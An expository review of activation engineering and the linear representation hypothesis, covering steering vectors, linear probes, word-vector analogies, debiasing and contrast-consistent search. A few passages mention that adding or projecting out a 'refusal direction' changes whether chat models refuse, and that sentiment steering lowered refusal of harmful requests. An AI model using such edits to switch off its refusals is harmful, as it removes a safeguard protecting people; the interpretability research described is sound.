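# Activation engineering and the evidence for semantic directions in language models

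## What does it mean to say that a meaning is a direction?

Activation engineering is a family of methods that control a language model by editing its activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) named the practice in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* and defined it as modifying activations at inference time, while the trained model is running. The methods rely on the claim that attributes of a text, such as its sentiment, topic or truth, correspond to directions in the space of activations. If there is a direction for cheerfulness, a researcher who finds it can shift the activations along it to get more cheerful text. This claim is known as the linear representation hypothesis, though people use that name for several different things.

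Fine-tuning and prompting are older ways to change what a model writes. Fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen examples, which changes its weights, the numbers learned in training that the model applies to every input. Prompting changes only the input text. Activation engineering leaves both the weights and the prompt as they are and changes the activations, the intermediate results the model computes, for as long as someone applies the edit. It requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a chat service usually don't have, but it might produce behaviour that no prompt can. Turner and colleagues imagine a model trained on text by eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. Because none of that text was both eloquent and mathematical, they conjecture that there may be no prompt that brings out eloquent mathematics, while an edit to the activations might switch on both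 abilities together.

### From text to vectors

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens and gives each one a number from a fixed vocabulary. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives the example that "cat" might become 1777. A table then maps that number to a list of numbers called the token's embedding, which is the same wherever the token occurs.

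The token's vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Each block adds its output to the token's vector instead of overwriting it, and the running total is called the residual stream. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the residual stream at a given token and layer as the token's embedding plus the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to and including that layer. After the last layer, an output step turns the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

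An activation here means the list of numbers a model holds for one token at one layer. In GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Turner and colleagues used, the list has 1,600 entries, so an activation is a point in 1,600-dimensional space, or equally an arrow from the origin to that point. Unlike an embedding, an activation depends on context. Braun gives the example of the reply "Not too bad actually", in which "bad" alone suggests the wrong sentiment. Attributes like truth or honesty belong to whole statements, so it makes little sense to look for them in the embedding of a single word.

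The additive design also explains why editing is so easy. A researcher can add a vector to the residual stream at layer 14, just as the model's own layers add theirs, and every later layer receives it as part of its input.

### Reading, adding and projecting out

A direction is a vector v with as many entries as the activation. We assume for now that v has length one. Given an activation z, we can do three things with v.

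Reading an attribute means taking the dot product z · v, which multiplies matching entries and sums the results, to measure how far z extends along v. Steering replaces z with z + αv, where the number α, called the steering coefficient, sets the strength of the push along v. Projecting out replaces z with z − (z · v)v, which removes only the part of z that lies along v.

Two dimensions are enough to see it. Let v = (0.6, 0.8) stand for positive sentiment, and let z = (2, 1).

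| Operation | Calculation | Activation afterwards | Reading afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| Add 3v | (2, 1) + (1.8, 2.4) | (3.8, 3.4) | 5.0 |
| Project out v | (2, 1) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

The reading went up by exactly 3 because v has length one. For a vector v of any length, adding αv raises the reading by α times the squared length of v, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) derives in an appendix. The general formula for projecting out, given in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025), divides by the squared length, so the length of v doesn't affect the result. For example, (6, 8) points the same way as v but is ten times as long. Projecting it out still gives (0.8, −0.6), but adding three times it gives (20, 25).

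So a vector's length matters when it is added to activations but not when it is projected out. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) found both uses in a well-known study by Arditi and colleagues of how chat models refuse requests. Arditi and colleagues added a vector at its full length to activations, and separately scaled it to length one and projected it out. Both edits worked, and they reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both operations but object that "direction" meant an arrow with a definite length in one experiment and a line with no particular length in the other.

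The sentiment edit in the example also changes formality. Let u = (1, 0) stand for formality. The edit raises the reading of z along u from 2 to 3.8 because u · v = 0.6. One attribute can change without affecting the other only if their directions are perpendicular, meaning their dot product is 0. Braun cites a case in which steering a real model towards positive sentiment also lowered the rate at which it refused harmful requests.

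A reading of 0 along v also need not mean "neutral". If cheerful texts give readings of about 7 and gloomy ones about 4, then projecting out v sets the reading to 0, which is further towards gloom than a typical gloomy text.

All of this is arithmetic, and it holds for any vector, even a random one. We need experiments to find out whether the reading tracks sentiment and whether the model writes happier sentences after the edit.

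### Three claims under one name

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, pointed out that "linear" had been used for at least three different claims. The first is that pairs of examples that differ only in the attribute all differ by roughly the same vector, so that "queen" minus "king" is roughly parallel to "woman" minus "man". The second is that a linear rule, such as a dot product and a threshold, can recover the attribute from an activation. Researchers call such a rule a linear probe when they fit it to labelled examples. The third is that adding a suitable vector steers the model, changing the attribute in the output without changing other attributes. Park and colleagues remark that it is not clear in advance how these claims relate.

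A constant difference between paired words does not guarantee that the attribute is readable from a word's activation. Suppose the masculine and feminine words have activations (0, 0) and (1, 0) in one pair, and (5, 0) and (6, 0) in another. The difference is (1, 0) in both pairs, but the four points lie on a line in the order masculine, feminine, masculine, feminine, so no single threshold separates the masculine words from the feminine ones.

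The vector used to measure an attribute can also differ from the one used to add it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give each feature a representation vector, which is what the feature contributes to the activation, and a probe vector, which recovers the feature's strength. Their illustration uses a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature. Suppose each unit of cat contributes (1, 0) and each unit of happiness contributes (0.6, 0.8). A text with two units of cat and one of happiness then has the activation (2.6, 0.8). Measuring cat with (1, 0) gives 2.6, which is too high because part of the happiness contribution is counted as cat. Measuring it with (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to the happiness vector, gives exactly 2. But steering by adding this probe vector raises the cat reading by about 1.6 and lowers the correct happiness reading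 by about 0.9, whereas adding (1, 0) raises cat by 1 and leaves happiness unchanged.

Garg and colleagues also prove that a layer can store features linearly without those features being linearly readable. Suppose a layer must store m features, of which at most k are active in any one text. The number of dimensions it needs grows in proportion to k log(m/k) if any decoding method is allowed, but almost with the square of k if the decoding must be linear. A layer could therefore hold an exact weighted sum of feature vectors from which a nonlinear method can recover the features but a linear probe cannot.

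Experiments find the gap between reading and steering in trained models as well. Sadeghi and Becker started from the difference in means, which is the average activation of examples with an attribute minus the average of examples without it. A good probe should put little weight on dimensions where examples of the same kind already vary a lot, so they corrected the difference in means for that spread, by degrees:

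w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference in means, Σ is the covariance within the two groups, I is the identity matrix, and λ controls the correction; as λ grows, w returns to the direction of Δμ. The paper tested each direction in this family both as a probe and as a steering vector, in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, and compared the steering vectors at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe was not the best steering vector. The best steering vector was closer to the plain difference in means than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and attribute. The result covers directions computed from this formula, and probes trained in the usual way may behave somewhat differently.

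*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, 2026) reports a much wider gap. From layer 5 onwards, a linear rule separated real entities from invented ones without error, but its direction was about 83 degrees, close to a right angle, from the one that made the model refuse to answer. Some angle between the two directions is to be expected, because being invented and prompting a refusal are different attributes. A rotation of only 15 degrees towards the refusal direction produced refusals on 73% and 60% of prompts for two kinds of entity not used to find it.

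*Representation Without Control* (2026), a study of risky choices after earlier gains and losses, reports a clearer failure. In a Gemma model, a linear probe could detect whether the earlier outcome counted as realized, even on prompts not used to fit it. Pushing activations along the same direction did not reliably change the model's later bets, probably because a probe picks up whatever correlates with its labels, whether or not later layers use it. For example, Park and colleagues note that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could pick up information about gender. Lee and colleagues therefore ask separately whether an attribute becomes linearly readable in the activations and whether the rest of the network uses it.

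Steering can also work when a method for reading activations fails to find the answer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested vectors that make a model carry out a task, such as naming a country's capital. In one Llama model, adding the vector produced the right capital 88.0% of the time. The logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to an activation from inside the network, ranked the answer among the ten most likely tokens only 5.6% of the time. However, the logit lens is just one linear method of reading activations, and a probe fitted to the task might have done better.

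Yao and colleagues explain the mathematics behind these mismatches. Recording the first entry of every activation in units a tenth the size makes that entry ten times larger. The first entry of a difference between two activations also becomes ten times larger, but a probe's first weight must become ten times smaller for the probe to give the same reading. Steering vectors and probes are both lists of 1,600 numbers, but they respond in opposite ways to a change of units, so the angle between them depends on the units chosen.

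As a remedy, Park and colleagues proposed a different rule for measuring lengths and angles, which makes attributes perpendicular whenever they can vary independently, as language and gender can. They proved that under this rule and some further assumptions, an attribute's reading and steering vectors become the same, and they found supporting evidence in LLaMA-2. The proof covers only the last layer, as Lee and colleagues point out, but researchers mostly steer in the middle of the network.

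### The strong and the weak hypothesis

A further question is how many attributes have directions. Lee and colleagues use a distinction from a 2024 essay by Lewis Smith between two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The strong version is that all the features a network uses are directions in its activation space, and the weak version is that some are.

One counterexample is enough to refute the strong form, and there are several, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle that no single direction can capture. Braun considers the strong form almost certainly false for transformer language models. Bartoszcze and colleagues, who are more sympathetic to the programme, also find much stronger support for the weak form than for the strong one. Activation engineering needs only the weak form, and only for the attributes someone wants to control. But the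 weak form's claim about "some features" is so modest that Lee and colleagues doubt it can be refuted as it stands.

Even for one attribute, the claim that it is a direction can be stronger or weaker. According to Braun, people often assume that the same direction works in every context and even across languages, that moving further along it strengthens the attribute smoothly, and that other attributes have perpendicular directions. Real models meet these conditions partially. A direction may change from layer to layer, and pushing along it may stop having any effect beyond some strength. A statement such as "honesty is a direction in this model" is therefore vague unless the author specifies which layer, which texts, and whether the evidence came from reading the attribute or from changing it.

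## Where did the idea come from before it was tried on large language models?

Researchers did arithmetic with meanings long before anyone edited the activations of a large language model. Cognitive scientists had proposed that an analogy forms a parallelogram. If words are points in a space, the step from "man" to "woman" should have the same length and direction as the step from "king" to "queen". Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) recount in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* that interest in this model revived when neural networks began to produce word vectors. A word vector, like a token's embedding, is the same wherever the word occurs.

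### Analogies by arithmetic

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, took word vectors from a small language model trained only to predict the next word in 320 million words of broadcast news. Although the training included no explicit information about grammar or gender, "apple" minus "apples" was roughly the same vector as "car" minus "cars", and similar regularities held for relations of meaning.

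To answer the question "man is to woman as king is to what?", they computed

y = king − man + woman

where each word stands for its vector, scaled to length one. No word is likely to lie exactly at y, so they searched the vocabulary for the word with the highest cosine similarity to y. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. The word they reported was "queen".

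They also wrote 8,000 questions about grammar, such as "good is to better as rough is to what?". With the best vectors, 39.6% of the answers were correct, compared with a small fraction of a percent for guessing. The score was 62.2% for verbs and 23.9% for adjectives.

A second paper from the same year, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013), made the method famous. Its word vectors came from much simpler networks, which made it practical to train on six billion words of news. One of these, the skip-gram network, learns a vector for each word by predicting the words around it. The paper also introduced what became known as the Google analogy test, with 8,869 questions about meaning, mostly geography, and 10,675 about grammar. The best skip-gram vectors scored 65.6%, with only the exact expected word counted as correct. In the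 paper's examples, Paris − France + Italy gives Rome, but the same method wrongly gives "plutonium" as the chemical symbol for uranium and "Yahoo" as Google's counterpart to Microsoft's Steve Ballmer.

Near the end of that paper, Mikolov and colleagues report that averaging the differences from ten example pairs, instead of using one, raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so their method was already the difference in means that later work on activation engineering computes from activations.

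### What the analogy scores measured

The Google test covers few relations, and they are fairly easy. Over half of its questions about meaning concern countries and their capitals. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built a broader test called BATS, with 50 word pairs for each of 40 relations. They trained word vectors with GloVe, a popular method that uses counts of which words occur together. Their vectors scored 80.4% on the Google test, above the roughly 75% that GloVe's developers had reported, but 28.5% on BATS.

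The results vary widely around the average. In a follow-up, *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) broke down the results by type of relation and compared the offset from a single pair with the average offset over many pairs.

| Type of relation | Example | GloVe, one pair | GloVe, average of many pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | follow, followed | 59.9% | 68.8% |
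| World knowledge | Athens, Greece | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Dictionary relations | sofa, couch | 10.9% | 13.0% |
| Word formation | able, unable | 10.2% | 11.2% |

Averaging helps most where a single pair already works fairly well. It does little for relations such as synonyms and opposites. There is no obvious reason, for example, why the step from "sofa" to "couch" should match the step from "car" to "automobile".

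Vectors can contain information about a relation even when adding an offset scores poorly. Drozd and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise words of the right kind, such as words ending in "-ness", and combined its output with closeness to the question word. With skip-gram vectors, this raised accuracy on word formation from 11.2% to 45.6%.

A worse problem with the scoring was that the standard procedure bars the three words in the question from being the answer, although the equation in both 2013 papers looks as if it picks the nearest word out of the whole vocabulary. Mikolov and colleagues mention this exclusion in a parenthesis. It can turn a failure into a success, even though it sounds harmless because a person wouldn't answer "king" either.

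This example uses five made-up word vectors in two dimensions. All have length 65, so scaling them to length one would not change any of the angles. Here, king − man + woman = (55, 20). Reversing the gender step gives king − woman + man = (71, 12).

| Word | Vector | Angle from king − man + woman | Angle from king − woman + man |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (63, 16) | 6° | 5° |
| queen | (52, 39) | 17° | 27° |
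| man | (33, 56) | 40° | 50° |
| woman | (25, 60) | 47° | 58° |
| apple | (0, 65) | 70° | 80° |

The nearest word to the result is "king". The test excludes "king", "man" and "woman", so the answer becomes "queen", which counts as a success. But the step from "man" to "woman" is (−8, 4), while the step from "king" to "queen" is (−11, 23), almost three times as long and in a different direction, so the four words don't form a parallelogram. "Queen" is chosen because it is the closest remaining word to "king", and it would be chosen even if we moved the wrong way.

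Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, found a similar effect with real vectors. When he allowed the question's own words as answers, the nearest word was the starting word ("king" in the example) in 93% of cases, and the word whose vector had been added ("woman") in another 5%. He then excluded those words again, ignored the example pair, and returned the nearest neighbour of the starting word. This solved 70% of the questions about plurals. Moving in the opposite direction still solved 45% of them.

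Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) got a similar result with a different set of vectors, trained on Google News. *Fair is Better than Sensational* reports that accuracy on the Google test fell from 74% to 21% when the input words were allowed as answers. Most answers then took the form "man is to king as woman is to king". Excluding input words can also make a correct answer impossible. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) gives the example "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", where the correct answer, "white", is also an input word.

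The offsets still help to find the right word. In Linzen's main set of vectors, the full method scored 60% overall, against about 24% for the nearest neighbour alone, and it beat his simple baselines in every category. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) tests whether the differences between true pairs resemble one another more than chance would predict, without searching for an answer word. They do on BATS, though only weakly for relations of meaning. So word vectors contain some consistent offsets, especially for grammar. But the offsets are short and noisy compared with the distances between words, and the famous scores exaggerated how often they lead to the right word. There are several competing theories of why the consistent offsets arise in training.

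Steering a language model at least avoids this scoring trick. No rule forbids the model from producing what it would have written without the added vector, so researchers can see when the vector has no effect.

### Projecting out gender

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) tried to remove gender from word vectors by projecting out the direction used to add it. They had noticed that analogies drawn from word vectors often repeat stereotypes. Their questionnaire for crowd workers gave "doctor is to man as nurse is to woman" as an example of a stereotype and "king is to man as queen is to woman" as an appropriate analogy.

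Their method first finds a gender direction from the differences between pairs such as "she" and "he". It then projects this direction out of words that should be neutral, such as "doctor", but leaves the gender in words like "brother" and "sister" because it is part of their definition.

The analogy in the title of "Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" is weaker evidence than it looks, because the procedure that produced it barred input words as answers. When Nissim and colleagues allowed them, the vectors completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to..." with "computer programmer". They object that the original test could never have returned this unbiased answer, though they cite other evidence that word vectors are biased.

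*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) raised a more serious objection to debiasing. It examined two debiasing methods and found that they greatly reduced bias under the definition they used, but that one could still recover the bias from the distances between the supposedly neutral words.

A toy example shows how stereotypes can remain in word vectors after gender is projected out. Let the first entry of each vector be gender, and suppose "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8), "receptionist" is (0.5, 0.7) and "carpenter" is (−0.6, −0.7). Projecting out gender gives (0, 0.8), (0, 0.7) and (0, −0.7). "Nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "carpenter", so someone who knows the stereotype for two of these words can work out the third. The second entry was never a gender direction itself, but it correlated with gender in the text that produced the vectors, and the projection leaves it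 unchanged.

This is a warning against judging the removal of a direction from a language model's activations by measuring along that same direction, because after projection the result will always be zero. A separate test is needed to show whether later computation can still recover the attribute from other information in the activations.

### Adding a smile

Word vectors let researchers move from one existing word to another, but image generators also let them see what lies in between. An image generator turns a latent vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, into a picture, and some come with an encoder that turns a picture into a latent vector.

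Larsen and colleagues cite the word-vector results as their inspiration in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2015). They took face photographs labelled for attributes such as eyeglasses and used an encoder to turn each one into a latent vector. For each attribute, they subtracted the mean vector of the images without it from the mean vector of the images with it. When they added this difference to the latent vector of a new face and decoded the sum, they got the same face with eyeglasses, or with a fringe that matched the person's hair in colour and texture.

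The best-known attribute vector is the smile vector. The tutorial *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021), which credits it to Larsen and colleagues, describes a version made from two photographs of one person, by subtracting the latent vector of the neutral face from that of the smiling face. Adding a multiple of this smile vector s to the latent vector z of any neutral face, as z + ηs, gives that face a smile. The number η controls the smile's width, and a negative η removes a smile. η plays the same role as the steering coefficient in activation engineering, and the two photographs are a contrast pair.

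The pictures also made side effects obvious. Larsen and colleagues warn that the subtraction can't separate attributes that usually occur together, such as heavy makeup and lipstick. In their images, making a face male tended to add a moustache, because the men in the photographs had moustaches far more often than the women and the average difference between the groups therefore included one. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, proposed a correction that should work for different kinds of generator. It repeats some of the examples until the correlated attribute is equally common in both groups. Pairs of pictures of the same person already match in most other attributes, which is a good argument for using contrast pairs in text as well.

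An image generator's only input is its latent vector, so it is obvious where to add the smile. A transformer is harder to edit because it has an activation for every token at every layer, and anyone editing it must choose which ones to change. Those activations also don't usually come with labels for what they mean. The first attempts to steer language models by editing their activations used gradients to deal with both problems.

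### Two forerunners in language models

A gradient shows how to change each of many numbers to increase a score most quickly. Training uses gradients to adjust a model's weights. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri and colleagues (2020) kept GPT-2's weights fixed and instead used gradients to adjust its activations as it generated text.

They paired GPT-2 with an attribute model, which estimates the probability p(a | x) that a text x has the desired attribute a. For topics this could be as simple as a list of words, so that the score depends on how likely the next word is to come from the list. For sentiment they trained a small classifier on GPT-2's own activations. Generating each new token then takes several steps. GPT-2 first processes the text as usual. The attribute model scores the result, and a backward pass through the network computes the gradient

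g = ∇ log p(a | x)

with respect to H, the stored keys and values that the attention blocks have computed for earlier tokens. The program then moves H a short way along g, scaled for its length, and usually repeats this a few times before it recomputes the probabilities and picks a token.

Following the gradient alone can produce text that scores well on the classifier but makes no sense. Dathathri and colleagues therefore penalised changes that moved the next-token probabilities far from GPT-2's original ones, and also mixed the edited probabilities with the originals. In their tests on topics, human raters judged nearly half of the steered passages to be on topic, compared with about one in ten from unmodified GPT-2.

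If the classifier is linear, it computes p = σ(w · h) from an activation h, where w holds its weights and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gradient of log p with respect to h is then (1 − p)w, so the push on h is always along the fixed direction w and weakens as p approaches 1. But the backward pass carries this push through GPT-2's layers to the stored keys and values, where its direction depends on the text so far. The method can therefore adapt its edit to each sentence, which a fixed vector can't do. It requires an attribute model, plus extra forward and backward passes for every token. Later methods that add a fixed vector need no backward passes during generation, and many of them need no trained classifier.

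Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) moved the gradients to an earlier stage. Their paper, *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, asked whether some vector, added to the activations of an unmodified GPT-2, would make it write a particular sentence. For a target sentence with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, they searched for the vector z that maximises

Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z)

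which is the log of the probability that the model writes exactly that sentence when z is present. They started from random numbers and improved z by gradient steps, with the weights frozen. For sentences from several kinds of English text, the vectors they found reproduced the target almost perfectly, with a score above 99 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap.

This alone is little evidence for semantic directions, because an optimiser with several hundred adjustable numbers might find a vector that forces out a sentence without resembling anything GPT-2 computes on ordinary text. Subramani and colleagues got more relevant evidence by doing arithmetic with the vectors they had found. They averaged the vectors for positive restaurant and business reviews, subtracted the average for negative ones, and added a multiple of the difference to the vector of a new negative review. GPT-2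 then tended to write a positive version of the review, about as well as systems built specially for the task. A difference computed from some sentences therefore carried over to others, which would not happen if the vectors were unrelated to each other.

This method works like the smile vector, except that GPT-2 is the generator and a compute-intensive search replaces the encoder. The search has to run separately for each sentence, including each new sentence to be rewritten. Activation Addition, which Turner and colleagues introduced the following year, avoids the search by subtracting the activations the model computes when it processes two contrasting prompts.

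## Can semantic attributes be read from activations with a linear rule?

Results with word vectors and image generators gave researchers a reason to look for directions inside language models. The standard tool is the linear probe, which reads an attribute from the activations without changing the model's output.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose we want to know whether a model's activations contain information about sentiment. We collect reviews labelled positive or negative, run each one through the model, and record the activation at one layer, usually for the last token. Each review gives us a vector z and a label. The probe has the same form as the linear classifier in the gradient example for GPT-2, with an extra number b that moves the threshold:

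p = σ(w · z + b)

Training adjusts the weights w and the number b until p, the estimated probability that the review is positive, fits the labels. The language model does not change. If the attribute is a number, such as a year, the probe omits σ and predicts the number directly.

A perfect score on the training reviews may mean nothing. In d dimensions, a linear rule can separate up to d + 1 points in general position under any labelling at all. In a plane, for instance, general position means that three points don't lie on one line, and a straight line can then split them in every possible way. To see why this holds for any d, append a 1 to each activation, so that b becomes one more weight. General position means that the d + 1 extended vectors are linearly independent. Stacked as rows, they form an invertible matrix Z, so the equation

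Zw = y

has a solution for every y, including one whose entries we set to 1 or −1 by tossing coins. In GPT-2-XL, whose activations have 1,600 entries, a probe could fit random labels on 1,601 reviews without an error. With 3,202 reviews it could still fit exactly half of all possible labellings.

Researchers therefore score the probe on held-out examples, which were not used in training. If the labels were assigned by coin toss, the probe gets about 50% of these right, however well it fitted the training set. If it gets 90% right on 1,000 held-out reviews, luck can't plausibly explain the result, so a linear rule can recover the labels from activations of similar texts. The held-out examples also must not be too closely related to the training examples. When Gurnee and Tegmark predicted release dates of songs and books, they kept all works by one artist on the same side of the split so that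 a probe could not do well by identifying the artist.

### A board inside a list of moves

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip the opponent's discs by enclosing them. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on lists of legal moves, such as A4, without showing it the board or the rules. They then used probes to try to read the state of the board from the model's activations. Linear probes did poorly, but probes with an extra nonlinear layer did well, which looked like evidence against linear directions.

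Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network, with eight layers and 512-entry activations, but changed the labels. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than by whether it was black or white. They tested the probes on 1,000 held-out games.

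| Method | Labels | Accuracy, worst to best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the likeliest state | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 62.2–75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe | black, white, empty | 63.4–98.7% |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 90.9–99.6% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a separate study, got almost the same figures for "mine" and "yours", from 90.8% to 99.5%.

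The mine/yours labels work much better than the black/white labels with a linear probe, even though either set can be worked out from the other if you know whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. In the other two cases it is white. If the four cases are the corners of a square, with ownership on one axis and whose turn it is on the other, the two black cases are at opposite corners and no straight line separates them from the white ones. A linear probe therefore can't work out colour from ownership and turn, though a nonlinear probe can. The 75% is also about what we'd expect from a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest, because roughly half the squares are empty on average over a game.

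A linear probe may therefore fail only because someone picked the wrong labels, a risk Nanda and colleagues call "projecting our preconceptions". They also describe a hypothetical neuron whose activation is the squared distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but represents squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law of gravity, linearly. However, a researcher who can redefine the attribute after every failure is hard to prove wrong. The Othello result avoids this problem because a different kind of experiment, described at the end of this section, supports the same labels.

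### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for representations of the real world, which is far larger than Othello. They ran names such as "Caspian Sea" through the Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activation for each name's last token. They did the same for dates, using historical figures, works of entertainment and newspaper headlines.

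The scores below are for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A perfect probe gets 1, and one that always guesses the mean gets about 0.

| Names | Attribute | Linear probe, R² | Nonlinear probe, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | coordinates | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | coordinates | 0.864 | 0.869 |
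| Places in New York City | coordinates | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | year of death | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | release date | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines | publication date | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probes, which had 256 extra neurons, scored almost no higher than the linear ones, so whatever information the activations hold about place and time seems to be available to a linear rule. Probes scored higher on larger models, and the scores rose through roughly the first half of the layers before levelling off. The result for New York was weak, probably because many of the schools, bridges and housing blocks on that list are obscure.

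### A truth direction without labels

All of these probes need correct labels, which is a problem for truth because people may want a model's help with questions they can't answer themselves. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a truth direction from logical consistency alone, using a method they called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS).

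CCS starts from yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and builds a contrast pair from each one, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No". The most obvious difference between the two activations is the last word. To remove it, the method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every x⁺ and the average "No" activation from every x⁻. It then trains a linear probe p to make this sum small over all the questions:

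[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always gave 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities towards 0.

On ten sets of questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. These averages leave out one of the six models, which had already trained on most of the questions. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's own accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS did not drop. This suggests that CCS found something other than a prediction of the model's next word.

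Burns and colleagues still used labels for one step. Consistency can't determine which end of the direction means "yes", so for simplicity they chose the end that gave the higher accuracy on the test set. They suggest a way to make this choice without labels in principle.

A more damaging objection is that properties unrelated to truth can be just as consistent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of a question satisfies the formula perfectly. For example, p(x⁺) could be 1 and p(x⁻) could be 0 for every question with an even number of letters, and the reverse for every other question. Both terms would then be zero for every question, although p has nothing to do with the answers.

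The proof doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can compute such a property, or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested CCS probes on film reviews, adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the probes' accuracy in classifying the review's sentiment fell to chance, and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt stated what a character, Alice, thought of the film, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

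They also found that CCS made much the same predictions as principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the direction along which data vary most. So the consistency formula probably contributes little, and CCS picks up whatever varies most after the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed. Zou and colleagues' reading method, introduced with representation engineering, relies on a similar idea. On ordinary prompts, the most prominent direction followed the correct answers fairly well, which is evidence that a direction for correctness exists. But the method doesn't guarantee this, and on another set of questions the most prominent direction may follow the opinion of someone in the text.

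### From a subject to a fact

Many facts don't fit on a single line. "Miles Davis plays the trumpet" connects a subject to one of many possible objects, so a single number per subject isn't enough. The linear version of the claim is that for each relation, such as "plays the instrument", there is a matrix W and a vector c for which

Wz + c

approximates the activation from which the model would produce the object, where z is the activation for the subject.

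In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues (2023) estimated W by calculating how small changes in z affect the later activation for a few subjects, then averaging the results. For most relations, the map predicted the model's answers about other subjects better than random guessing. But linear methods did poorly on some relations. For example, GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods they compared matched its answers more than 6% of the time. They concluded that the model decodes this relation nonlinearly.

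Newer work suggests that some approximations also failed because the method for finding them was poor. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict a model's answer to a question about a sentence from the activation for the sentence alone, before the model had received the question. For tense and truthfulness, agreement between the probe's predictions and the model's answers scored above 0.90 out of 1 for both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. For identifying the language of a sentence, the score was 0.98 for Llama but only 0.62 for the smaller Gemma. Hernandez and colleagues' method came close to these results only on truthfulness.

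Valer and colleagues fitted their probe to the model's answers, whether or not they were right. Llama was bad at telling opinions from facts, but a linear rule could still predict its mistakes fairly well. Their four questions had between two and twenty possible answers, so the study doesn't overturn the finding about chief executives. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that linear maps work best for relations between things that often occur together in text, such as countries and their capitals.

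### What a good score can hide

A probe can still succeed on held-out data through memorisation if the same words appear in both the training and test data. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns that "walk" is a verb. It would do well on new sentences containing "walk", even if the activations encoded only the identity of each word.

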